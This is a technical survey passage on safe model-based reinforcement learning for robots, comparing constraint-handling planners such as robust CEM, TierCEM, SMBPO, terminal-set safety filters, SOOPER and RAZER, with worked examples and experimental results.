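RCE and a penalised search can use the same model, rule and samples and still move in opposite directions. Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a hazard and each plan is a single steering angle, where angles above zero lead into the hazard. The goal is behind the hazard, so the reward is 10 plus the angle. The search samples −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 degrees, with a mean of 4, and keeps five elites.

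A penalty of 100 per violating plan ranks the two safe plans first, but only violating plans are left to fill the other three elite places. These all carry the same penalty, so the planner selects the three with the highest reward, which are the ones that steer deepest into the hazard. RCE discards violating plans when at least one plan is safe, so it would leave those places empty. Wen and Topcu's ranking would fill them with the mildest violations, if the angle is used to measure violation. This comparison ignores that their refit also weights the elites by reward.

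| Selection rule | Elites (degrees) | New mean | Safe samples in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | −3, −1, 7, 9, 11 | 4.6 | 20% |
| Constrained CEM | −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 36% |
| RCE | −3, −1 | −2 | 98% |

The last column applies if the program draws the next batch from a Gaussian fitted to the elites. In the first batch, 25% of the samples were safe. In the next, that share is slightly lower for the penalised search and higher for the other two.

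Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing, because the plans would stay in the same order. A penalty of 100 per degree would help, because the three places would then go to the plans at 1, 3 and 5 degrees. With five or more safe samples, the penalised search and RCE would not differ. The problem arises only when safe samples are scarce, but they typically are near a hazard.

RCE's smaller elite set can make the search end too early. If only one plan survives, the fitted spread is zero and the search stops there, even if a better safe plan lies nearby. Implementers can prevent this by setting a minimum spread. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises matching the minimum to the scale of the controls, because a value that is too small may not keep the search from stopping early, and one that is too large keeps the samples needlessly broad.

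### Results in Safety Gym

Liu and colleagues compared RCE with two penalised planners, CEM and random shooting, that used the same kinds of learned model. Random shooting draws a single large batch of plans and takes the best without refitting. The robot had to avoid vases and hazard areas, and the tasks numbered 2 contain more of both. The table gives violations during the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three random seeds.

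| Task | RCE | CEM with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184.33 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 600.67 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 103.67 | 139.33 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509.33 |

RCE had the fewest violations on every task and earned slightly less reward. Penalised CEM had 3 to 15 times as many violations. Three seeds are few, but gaps this large are unlikely to be luck. They are less clear evidence of the drift in the steering example, because random shooting never refits and so can't drift, yet it still violated the constraint far more often than RCE. Some of the gap must have another cause, perhaps a penalty that was too small or a batch with too few safe plans.

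During training, each planner collects its own data and so ends up with a different model, which confounds the comparison. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) removes this confounder in a later test by fixing the dynamics model, the classifier and the random seed and changing only the search. RCE again had the lowest cost. When the robot came to a difficult layout, RCE gave up some reward and had no violations, while both penalised planners had a burst of them.

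In all of these experiments, $c$ was Liu and colleagues' learned classifier rather than a hand-written rule, so some of the counts may reflect the classifier's mistakes. A hand-written rule would replace $c$ in step 3 and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This would eliminate the classifier's errors but not the dynamics model's.

On Point Goal 1, the planners converged after 5,000 initial steps of random actions and 5,000 further steps. The model-free TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4,000,000 steps, which is 400 times as many, although the paper calls the planners "40 times more sample efficient".

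### What newer sampling planners changed

*SafeDreamer* (2023) uses constrained CEM to plan in the latent space of a world model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) argues that constrained CEM treats its cost estimates as exact, and replaces the fixed cost limit with a threshold computed from the estimated costs of a learned policy's plans. If no sampled plan meets this threshold, the agent uses the policy's plans. The search then depends less on the absolute accuracy of the estimates, but the designer no longer sets the limit, because the threshold changes with the policy.

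*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* uses sampling only to produce an initial plan. It then refines that plan by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, each with a learned safety constraint at every step.

Many other recent planners use model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead of CEM. MPPI averages all the sampled sequences, not just the elites, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. *Projection-Retraction MPPI* (2026) points out that the standard form handles constraints only through penalties and therefore can't enforce a hard one. Discarding sequences works poorly here too. According to *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), it reduces the effective number of samples, so a few dominate the average.

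Several planners therefore repair unsafe samples instead of discarding them. *Projection-Retraction MPPI* moves each sampled input onto the set that satisfies the constraints. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) passes the sampled controls through a safety filter, which corrects unsafe actions, and filters the final control again before the robot executes it. The second pass is needed because the final control is an average of the samples, and an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If half the samples go left around a pillar and half go right, their average goes straight into it. RCE avoids this by executing one of its samples instead of their mean. The survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) cautions that repair strictly enforces a constraint only when the correction is exact. It also cautions that repair distorts the distribution of samples, so the result may not be the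 best safe plan.

Other planners change how samples are drawn or weighted. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025), a planner for groups of robots, shifts the sampling distribution beforehand so that samples satisfy the constraints with a chosen probability. *BC-MPPI* (2025) keeps every sample but multiplies its weight by the estimated probability that it is feasible. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) keeps the penalties, but a very large fixed penalty weight makes the robot overcautious, so it draws many weights at random while the robot is running and selects from those that yield feasible trajectories.

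### When no plan satisfies every rule

A planner with a strictly hard constraint has no output when it finds no feasible plan. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that an auxiliary controller then has to take over, and that disturbances, model errors and state estimation errors all make failure to find a feasible plan likely. RCE's fallback gives the planner an output in this case, but the constraint is then "hard" only in the sense that the robot obeys it whenever the search finds a plan that satisfies it.

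Planners that use an optimisation solver often add *slack variables*. If the rule is $g(\hat s_t)\le 0$, the planner solves

$$\max\ \sum_t \bigl(r(\hat s_t,a_t)-w\,\sigma_t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\hat s_t)\le\sigma_t,\quad \sigma_t\ge 0 .$$

The slack $\sigma_t$ is the amount by which the plan breaks the rule at step $t$, and $w$ is the penalty per unit of slack. *ElastiQP* (2026) stresses a difference from an ordinary penalty. In the convex problems it treats, a large enough $w$ makes the slack exactly zero whenever the rules are compatible, and the solution is the one that the hard constraints would have given. When the rules are incompatible, the plan approaches the smallest possible violation as $w$ grows, according to *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies building control. A heating system that can't reach 20 degrees by morning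 would then get as close as it can.

This works because the penalty is proportional to the violation. Suppose each metre of intrusion into a safety zone earns 2 units of reward, and let $\sigma$ be the intrusion in metres. With a penalty of $100\sigma$, no intrusion increases the total reward. With a penalty of $100\sigma^2$, the best plan intrudes by 0.01 metres, because very small violations incur almost no penalty. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) used squared slacks in its tests with real robots and slightly enlarged the safety distance, since softened constraints can allow collisions.

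Nonzero slack at least shows when the planner could not meet the hard constraints. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, counts the replanning steps at which this happens. A designer could also use nonzero slack to trigger a backup controller. If the solver fails altogether, *Safe-Ballbot* keeps its previous plan, which satisfied the constraints for an earlier forecast of the obstacles' positions.

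When a plan can't satisfy every rule, someone has to decide which to break. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) extends constrained CEM by ranking samples first by the number of rules they break, then by the size of the violations, and last by reward. Counting treats all rules as equal, so a car that breaks two rules by leaving its lane and failing to signal ranks below one that breaks a single rule by hitting a pedestrian. Designers could write exceptions in advance, such as allowing a car to use a bike lane to avoid a crash, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) finds that listing every combination is often intractable.

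Weights on the slacks can express priorities. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) simulated a pedestrian whose detected position suddenly changed by a metre, and found that well-chosen weights did about as well as its own explicit priority order. It adds that such weights become harder to find as the number of slacks grows.

In a strict priority order, no improvement on a lower rule can make up for breaking a higher one. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into the cross-entropy method (CEM) and calls the result TierCEM. TierCEM removes the samples that break the first rule, then those that break the second, and so on. If a rule would remove all the remaining samples, TierCEM keeps the ones that break it least and skips the rules below it for that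 round.

The experiment used a simulated robot whose lane to the goal runs through a forbidden disc. The robot has to leave the lane, enter the disc or give up. Each method had 20 runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the disc | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CEM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One penalty weight, 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| One penalty weight, 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate weights, disc 25 times lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
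| TierCEM, disc above lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Under constrained CEM, the robot stood still, which satisfies both rules. With a single weight, the robot entered the disc in every run at each setting from 0.05 to 2, and at 5 it mostly stalled. Separate weights at a ratio of 25 to 1 matched TierCEM. But when the lane had priority and the ratio was 5 to 1, the robot left the lane in 6 of 20 runs.

TierCEM reached the goal only because Roldan Sanchez and colleagues had ranked a third requirement, progress towards the goal, above both safety rules. When they ranked it last, TierCEM stood still too. Neither safety rule was hard in the version that succeeded, because the planner would have crossed the disc if every plan that made progress crossed it. A designer who wants a hard rule has to rank it above the task and accept that the robot will sometimes do nothing.

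Some designers cannot rank all their rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes *rulebooks*, which allow two rules to have equal rank or to be incomparable, for instance rules for the safety of property and the safety of animals. This represents the designer's priorities more accurately than an invented ranking, but it can leave the planner with several plans and no basis for choosing between them.

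The planner also applies a priority order only to predicted outcomes. In a simulated block-pushing task, with progress ranked first and the obstacle second, TierCEM violated the obstacle rule in 0.5% of time steps when it planned with the exact simulator and in 10.4% when it planned with a learned world model. Constrained CEM kept violations at 0.4% with the learned model but left the block almost twice as far from the goal. A separate test compared kinds of error, with five seeds per condition. Noise in the measured distances to the hazards made the robot overcautious, and it never arrived. When the distances were exact but the dynamics model had the speed wrong by 80%, the robot arrived and broke the rules in three of the five runs.

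Standing still keeps a robot out of the disc only if the robot can stop in time. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the disc experiment with a robot that has momentum, starting it 1.6 units from the disc and making avoiding the disc the first priority. The robot went around the disc at a speed of 1.4, where it needs 0.82 units to stop, but entered the disc at a speed of 2, where it needs 1.67 units.

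## Avoiding states from which harm can no longer be prevented

The robot that started near the disc at a speed of 2 had not yet broken any rule, but it could no longer stop in time. A rule that forbids only entering the disc permits that starting state.

A state is *irrecoverable* if it lies outside the unsafe set but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads into the set. For the car approaching the wall, an engineer who knows the car's braking rate can calculate these states. A car that brakes at a rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 10 m/s and a true deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. If the car is 9 metres from the wall at that speed, it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it will crash whatever the planner does.

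Even a planner with a perfect model can reach a state where a collision is unavoidable if its horizon is too short. Suppose it looks one second ahead and earns reward for every metre driven. At 7.6 metres from the wall, it still finds an acceptable plan, because full braking for one second covers 7.5 metres and leaves the car 10 centimetres short of the wall. The car is still moving at 5 m/s at that point, but the collision happens after the horizon, so the planner doesn't check for it. Thomas and colleagues point out that such a planner never has to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop, which is two seconds here.

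A longer horizon doesn't help if the model is wrong. The car's learned model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² and therefore a stopping distance of $100/12\approx 8.33$ metres. A planner that brakes at the last moment the model allows will start braking 8.33 metres from the wall, and the real car will hit the wall at

$$\sqrt{10^2-2\cdot 5\cdot 8.33}\approx 4.1\ \text{m/s}.$$

The engineer could add the irrecoverable states to the unsafe set, for example by forbidding every distance below $v^2/10$. But that formula depends on the strength of the brakes, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

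### A penalty that no reward can outweigh

Thomas and colleagues, who ask the engineer only for the unsafe set, assume instead that from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions enters the unsafe set within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$. If the car's top speed is 10 m/s and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, $H^*$ is 20, because a car that can't stop in time will reach the wall within two seconds.

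Under this assumption, planning over a finite horizon is enough to avoid irrecoverable states when the model is exact. If a plan stays out of the unsafe set for $H^*+1$ steps, the state after its first action can't be irrecoverable, because an irrecoverable state would have led to a violation within the next $H^*$ steps.

The assumption is reasonable for collisions and falls, but not for slow failures. A drone that has flown too far to get home on its remaining battery may stay in the air for another twenty minutes. At ten steps per second, $H^*$ would be 12,000 steps, far more than a learned model can predict.

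Thomas and colleagues train a policy instead of searching for plans at run time, partly because the search may be too slow for real-time control and partly because it ignores rewards beyond the horizon. They build safety into the policy's reward. In their modified problem, a system that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. They then need to determine how large $C$ has to be.

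Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, with $\gamma<1$. Call an action safe if it leads to a state that is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable. An unsafe action can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. A constant payment at every step from now on is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that payment, and one that starts $H^*$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^{H^*}$ times as much. The total is therefore at most

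$$\frac{(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, some course of action avoids the unsafe set forever, and it earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The best unsafe action is worse than the worst safe one if

$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

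With such a $C$, an optimal policy for the modified problem takes a safe action whenever one is available. The formula sets the penalty according to the largest reward the task can give, so no task reward can outweigh a violation, as a large enough one could in System III.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty has to exceed the following values.

| $H^*$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
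| 10 | 1.87 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 22.6 | 0.35 |
| 100 | about 37,600 | 1.73 |

The penalty $C$ must grow with $H^*$ because discounting gives less weight to harms further in the future. For the drone's 12,000 steps, $C$ would have to be about $10^{52}$ even at $\gamma=0.99$.

If the designer underestimates $H^*$, the penalty may fail. With $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of 3 is enough for $H^*=10$. But suppose one action earns 1 per step for 30 steps and then ends in a crash. Its value is $(1-4\cdot 0.9^{30})/0.1\approx 8.3$, while a safe course that earns 0.5 per step is worth 5, so the optimal policy would choose the crash.

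The published bound is also slightly too low on a strict reading of the assumption. The $H^*$ steps in the assumption start at the irrecoverable state, but those in the proof start one step earlier, at the action that leads there. The exponent should therefore be $H^*+1$, which raises the values for $\gamma=0.9$ from 1.87 to 2.19 and from 22.6 to 25.2.

### What changes when the model is uncertain

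The derivation so far uses the true dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model return a set $\hat T(s,a)$ of possible next states instead of a single prediction. The model is calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. They then calculate a pessimistic value for every action,

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}\ \underline Q(s',a'),$$

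where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. The minimum selects the worst next state that the model considers possible, and the maximum assumes that the agent does its best from there. Repeating this calculation from any starting guess always leads to the same $\underline Q$. Because the true next state is in the set, $\underline Q$ never exceeds the action's true value in the modified problem.

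Their theorem assumes a calibrated model, the $H^*$ assumption and a large enough $C$. Under these assumptions, if some action in a state has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. This is because every unsafe action has a true value, and therefore a pessimistic value, below that threshold.

The condition on the action's value matters in unfamiliar states. Suppose a car is on a wet road, its log contains no braking on wet roads, and $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=3$. The model's set of outcomes for braking includes an immediate skid into the wall, so braking gets a pessimistic value of $0.9\cdot(-3/0.1)=-27$, even though braking would be safe. Holding the speed earns 1 per step for ten steps and then ends in a certain crash, so its value is about −3.9. The policy therefore holds the speed. The theorem doesn't rule this out,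 because no action reaches the required value of 0. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the observed data and suggest that the condition can plausibly hold in states from the log.

Randomness in the system itself is harder to handle. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in an appendix. They call an action $p$-irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards has a probability of at least $p$ of entering the unsafe set, and they assume that a violation follows such an action within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula for $C$ gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H$ exceeds $p$, which is impossible because, as they note, $q$ can't exceed $p$. The sketch therefore doesn't yet provide a penalty. The difficulty is that an action that counts as safe may still carry a risk of almost $p$, so a larger penalty makes it look worse too.

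### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), works as follows.

1. A random policy collects the first data.
2. The current policy runs for one episode and adds the results to the log.
3. The algorithm refits an ensemble of neural networks to the log.
4. It takes the smallest and largest rewards seen so far and recalculates $C$ from them.
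5. Starting from states in the log, it runs the policy through the model for 10 steps at a time, choosing a random network from the ensemble for each prediction.
6. It updates its value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted transitions, then returns to step 2.

The theorem doesn't cover this algorithm, partly because the algorithm averages over the networks where the theorem takes the minimum. Suppose four networks predict a next state worth 9 and the fifth predicts a crash, worth −30. The minimum is −30, so the agent would avoid the action, but the average is 1.2, which makes the action look acceptable. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better in practice, and suspect that the minimum was too conservative and hindered exploration. The value of $H^*$ for their robots is also unknown. They say that the rollouts should ideally be longer than $H^*$,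 but longer rollouts accumulate more model error. They tried 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. The one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid must not fall, and the Cheetah must not touch the ground with its head. A violation ends the episode. The standard versions of three of these tasks give a bonus for every step the robot survives, which they removed so that the reward would not already contain the safety rule.

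Averaged over five seeds, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm with the penalty $C$ set to 0 also learned quickly but had more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the reduction. When the researchers fixed $C$ by hand at higher values, violations fell substantially and the return rose more slowly. These results support the claim that the penalty reduces violations, but they can't test the claim that an optimal policy has none, because the algorithm starts with random actions.

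### Ending every plan somewhere safe

Control theory has a solution that doesn't require $H^*$. The designer specifies a *terminal safe set* $\mathcal S_{\text{term}}$, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, and the planner accepts only plans that end there:

$$\hat s_t\notin\mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ for } t=1,\dots,H,\qquad \hat s_H\in\mathcal S_{\text{term}}.$$

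For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it stands still in front of the wall, and the controller would keep the brakes on. The car may still drive fast, but every plan has to end in a complete stop. The planner normally executes only the first action and then makes a new plan with a later stop, so the car has to carry out the stop only if something goes wrong.

With a terminal set, a horizon that is too short makes the car slow instead of dangerous. The planner that looked one second ahead drove into the wall when it had no terminal set. With one, a car that starts from rest stays at or below about 5 m/s, because it couldn't stop within one second from a higher speed.

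If the model is exact and a safe plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, and the proof is by induction. Let $\kappa$ be the known controller. By assumption, every state in $\mathcal S_{\text{term}}$ is safe, and $f(s,\kappa(s))$ is in $\mathcal S_{\text{term}}$ whenever $s$ is.

1. Suppose that at time $t$ the planner has a safe plan $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ with predicted states $\hat s_0,\dots,\hat s_H$, where $\hat s_0$ is the current state and $\hat s_H$ is in $\mathcal S_{\text{term}}$.
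2. The system executes $a_0$. Because the model is exact, the real next state is $\hat s_1$.
3. Remove $a_0$ from the plan and add $\kappa(\hat s_H)$ at the end. The new plan passes through $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H$, which the planner has already checked.
4. Its last state is $f(\hat s_H,\kappa(\hat s_H))$, which is in $\mathcal S_{\text{term}}$ by the assumption about $\kappa$. The new plan is therefore safe, and the argument repeats at time $t+1$.

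The proof also provides a fallback. A sampling search can miss a safe plan that exists, and the robust cross-entropy method then acts on one of the least bad plans it has found. A planner with a terminal set can instead store its last safe plan and continue with that. If the search keeps failing, the system reaches the terminal set, where $\kappa$ controls it.

When the model is wrong, step 2 fails. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 8.4 metres from the wall, and its model again predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s². The planner finds a plan to brake fully and stop 7 centimetres before the wall. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the model predicts a speed of 9.4 m/s, but the real speed is 9.5 m/s. Even at the predicted deceleration, the car now needs 7.52 metres to stop, and only about 7.4 metres remain, so the planner can no longer find a safe plan. The stored plan is to keep braking, which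 is the best the car can do, but it still hits the wall at 4 m/s.

Step 4 also depends on the true dynamics, because $\kappa$ has to keep the real system in the terminal set. This requires little knowledge for a parked car, but for a walking robot or a flying drone it requires knowing a stabilising controller and the region in which it works.

### Correcting a learner's actions

Terminal sets also work when a learned policy chooses the actions. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. (Engineers call the filter a shield when the rule is a temporal logic formula.) Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built such a filter with an ensemble of five neural networks, where earlier work had used a single Gaussian process. At every step it solves

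$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \|a^{\text{prop}}-a_0\|^2$$

subject to the constraints that the planned states stay within the limits and the last one lies in the terminal set. Here $a^{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action. If a safe plan can begin with that action, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it chooses the closest action with which a safe plan can begin.

Each network predicts a *tube*, a sequence of ellipsoids that are meant to contain the real states. The ellipsoids would normally grow quickly, because uncertainty accumulates with each prediction. Gronauer and colleagues limit this growth with a feedback rule that steers the system back towards the planned path when it deviates. The corrections use part of the motors' range, so the plan can use only the rest. All five tubes must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. The argument for safety holds as long as at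 least one of the five contains the real state at each step.

The designer supplies limits on the states and actions, along with a safe controller, which does not have to perform the task well. The limits must form a single convex region, so they can express a maximum joint angle but not a pillar in the middle of a room. The safe controller collects 8,000 samples before learning begins, which would take less than three minutes on a system that records 50 samples per second. Two of the competing methods instead used initial data that deliberately included violations. Gronauer and colleagues say that designing the safe controller usually takes only a few attempts, since it only has to hold the system steady in a small region. In their pendulum task, random actions served as the safe controller because they never swing the pendulum out of its permitted range.

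The method builds the terminal set itself, so the designer doesn't have to specify it. The set begins as the region spanned by the starting states and later expands to the region spanned by all states from which the filter found a safe plan. The filter uses the region from 5 to 20 training rounds earlier to avoid relying on recent model errors. Building the set this way saves the designer work but weakens the guarantee, because the method counts a state as safe if the learned model found a plan from it, and also includes the states in between, which nobody has checked.

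The filter's recursive feasibility argument is the induction above, except that it assumes the tubes contain the real trajectory instead of assuming an exact model. Gronauer and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because a learned model is accurate only where it has data. In the argument, the safe controller takes over when the stored plan runs out, but the implemented filter instead turns the hard constraints into penalties after $N$ consecutive failures to find a plan.

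Such failures were usually rare, at 0% to 2% of time steps, but in the robot arm task they reached about 39% in the worst case. Across this task and the three others (the pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone), the method had significantly fewer violations than the five methods it was compared with, and slightly lower rewards than the best of them. The pole was difficult because it is unstable when upright, so the growing terminal set soon included states from which the learner could not yet recover.

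Adding a rough physical model helped far more than any other change. The researchers gave each network a set of equations whose parameters were wrong by 20% and let it learn to correct the errors. Violations fell by about a factor of ten, to zero for the pendulum and nearly zero for the drone, and rewards did not fall. In a separate test on the pendulum, larger ensembles also reduced violations, while longer horizons sped up learning but increased violations.

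The method is far too slow for a real robot. With five networks and a horizon of five steps, solving the problem once for the pendulum took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds on one processor core, while the simulated drone needs a new action every 0.02 seconds. Doubling the horizon to ten steps raised the time to almost 8 seconds.

### Handing control to a safe policy

SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues, doesn't need a terminal set because its safe policy can take over at any moment. The learner may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

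$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $d$ is the budget. $Q$ is the predicted cost if the system takes $a_t$ and then follows the safe policy, plus a penalty for each step at which the model is uncertain.

Suppose the cost budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The system has incurred a cost of 1, the learner's next action would add 2, and the safe policy would add 6 from there. The total is 9, so the learner may act. Its following action would add 3, and the safe policy would then add 5. With the 3 already incurred, the total would be 11, so SOOPER rejects that action. The safe policy takes over instead and adds 6, for a total of 9.

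The check always includes the cost of handing over after the next action, so a handover within the budget is still available after that action. Wendl and colleagues use this in a proof by induction, where the safe policy plays the same role as the stored plan in the terminal-set proof. At the start of an episode, the safe policy alone meets the budget. Every action the learner takes leaves a handover within the budget, at least on average over the system's randomness. The proof assumes that the safe policy keeps control from the handover until the episode ends, although the published pseudocode repeats the check at every step. If the true dynamics are worse than every model the method considers plausible, the forecast $Q$ can be too low and the handover can come too late.

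The designer needs a policy that meets the budget from the usual starting states under every plausible model. The theory also requires known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and costs can change and on how complicated the dynamics are. In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks estimates the uncertainty, and the researchers choose the size of the penalty.

A learner that ignored the check during training would keep triggering it. SOOPER prevents this by ending each simulated episode when the safe policy would take over and giving the learner, as reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. The learner can then do better only by finding actions that earn more reward without triggering a handover. Without this feature, costs stayed high in both tasks tested.

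SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training in all five simulated tasks in which the safe policy came from a simulator with different dynamics. It also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that takes 60 actions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. When the car hits a tyre, its kinetic energy counts against the budget, so a fast collision counts for more than a slow one. Over five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the safe policy's reward and stayed within the budget.

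This guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a collision can still happen in any particular run. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work. Setting the budget to zero would not solve the problem, because the safe policy would then control every step. The costs and surcharges can't be negative, so the left side of the inequality could never be below zero.

A simpler backup is to brake. Wendl and colleagues compared braking with a learned backup policy on a navigation task in which the goal was halved in size. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as its backup, while a competing method started from the same policy but braked whenever its own check failed. Both met the constraint, but the braking version learned more slowly. A stopped robot is safe in this task, but it collects little data about how to reach the goal.

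## Turning model uncertainty into a safety margin

SOOPER increases its predicted cost wherever its model is uncertain. A planner that must avoid forbidden states can similarly stay further away from them when its predictions are less certain.

The simplest margin is a fixed one. Suppose the car's planner treats the wall as 2 metres closer than it is. At 10 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 8.33 metres, so the car starts braking 10.33 metres from the real wall. It actually needs 10 metres, so it stops in time. The same margin would be far too small on ice and needlessly large at 1 m/s, where the car needs only 10 centimetres to stop. A margin that depends on the model's uncertainty can be small where the model has plenty of data and large where it has little.

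### How RAZER estimates the risk of a plan

RAZER, a planner by Vlastelica and colleagues, searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It predicts the outcome of every candidate sequence with an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.

1. It places a group of *particles*, which are simulated copies of the system, at the current state.
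2. At each step it assigns every particle to a randomly chosen network and draws the particle's next state from the Gaussian that the network outputs.
3. It averages the variances that the networks output for the particles. This average estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.
4. It also runs a rollout without random draws for each network and measures how much the networks' outputs differ. This difference estimates the epistemic uncertainty.
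5. At each step it fits a Gaussian to the particles, which gives every state variable $i$ a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
6. It calculates the probability that the state lies in a forbidden box with sides $[a_i,b_i]$,
$$p_t=\prod_i\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right],$$
where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.
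7. It adds everything up, writing $\sigma^A_t$ and $\sigma^E_t$ for the square roots of the two uncertainties from steps 3 and 4:
$$\text{total cost}=\text{task cost}+w_A\sum_t\sigma^A_t-w_E\sum_t\sigma^E_t+w_S\cdot(\text{number of steps with }p_t>\delta).$$

CEM then keeps the sequences with the lowest total. The designer writes the box and the threshold $\delta$ by hand.

Suppose a robot has to keep its body below a ceiling at 0.70 metres. At one step of a plan, the particles have a mean height of 0.60 metres and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The ceiling is two standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated risk is 2.3%. RAZER penalises the plan if $\delta$ is 1% and accepts it if $\delta$ is 5%.

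For a single limit like this one, the threshold means that RAZER penalizes any mean height less than 2.33 standard deviations below the ceiling at $\delta=1\%$, or 1.64 at $\delta=5\%$. The highest mean height it accepts without a penalty therefore drops as the predictions become less certain.

| Standard deviation (m) | Highest accepted mean, δ = 5% (m) | Highest accepted mean, δ = 1% (m) |
|---|---|---|
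| 0.01 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| 0.05 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| 0.10 | 0.536 | 0.467 |

The Gaussian fit lets RAZER detect risks even when no particle fails. Chua and colleagues' planner averages the cost over its particles, so it detects a danger only if at least one particle fails. If the risk of hitting the ceiling is 2.3%, there is a 63% chance that none of 20 particles hits it, and the planner then treats the plan as harmless.

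However, the fit can also underestimate risk. Suppose a robot stays at 0.60 metres with probability 98% but stumbles and jumps to 0.80 metres with probability 2%. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.604 metres and a standard deviation of 0.028 metres, which puts the risk of touching the ceiling at 0.03%. The true risk is 2%, about 70 times as high. Vlastelica and colleagues note that the noise in one of their test robots produces a non-Gaussian distribution of states.

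Step 6 multiplies the probabilities for the separate state variables, which is correct only if they are independent. Suppose the forbidden region is a corner of a room where both coordinates are positive, and the predicted position is centred on the point where that region begins. Each coordinate is positive with probability 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But if the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, both are positive with probability

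$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin 0.9}{2\pi}\approx 0.43.$$

With a correlation of −0.9, the true probability would be only 0.07, so ignoring correlation can also make the planner too cautious.

### From the risk of one step to the risk of a plan

RAZER compares $\delta$ with the risk at each step, but a designer usually cares about the risk of the whole plan. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% risk, the plan's risk is $1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$. At 5% per step, it would be 79%.

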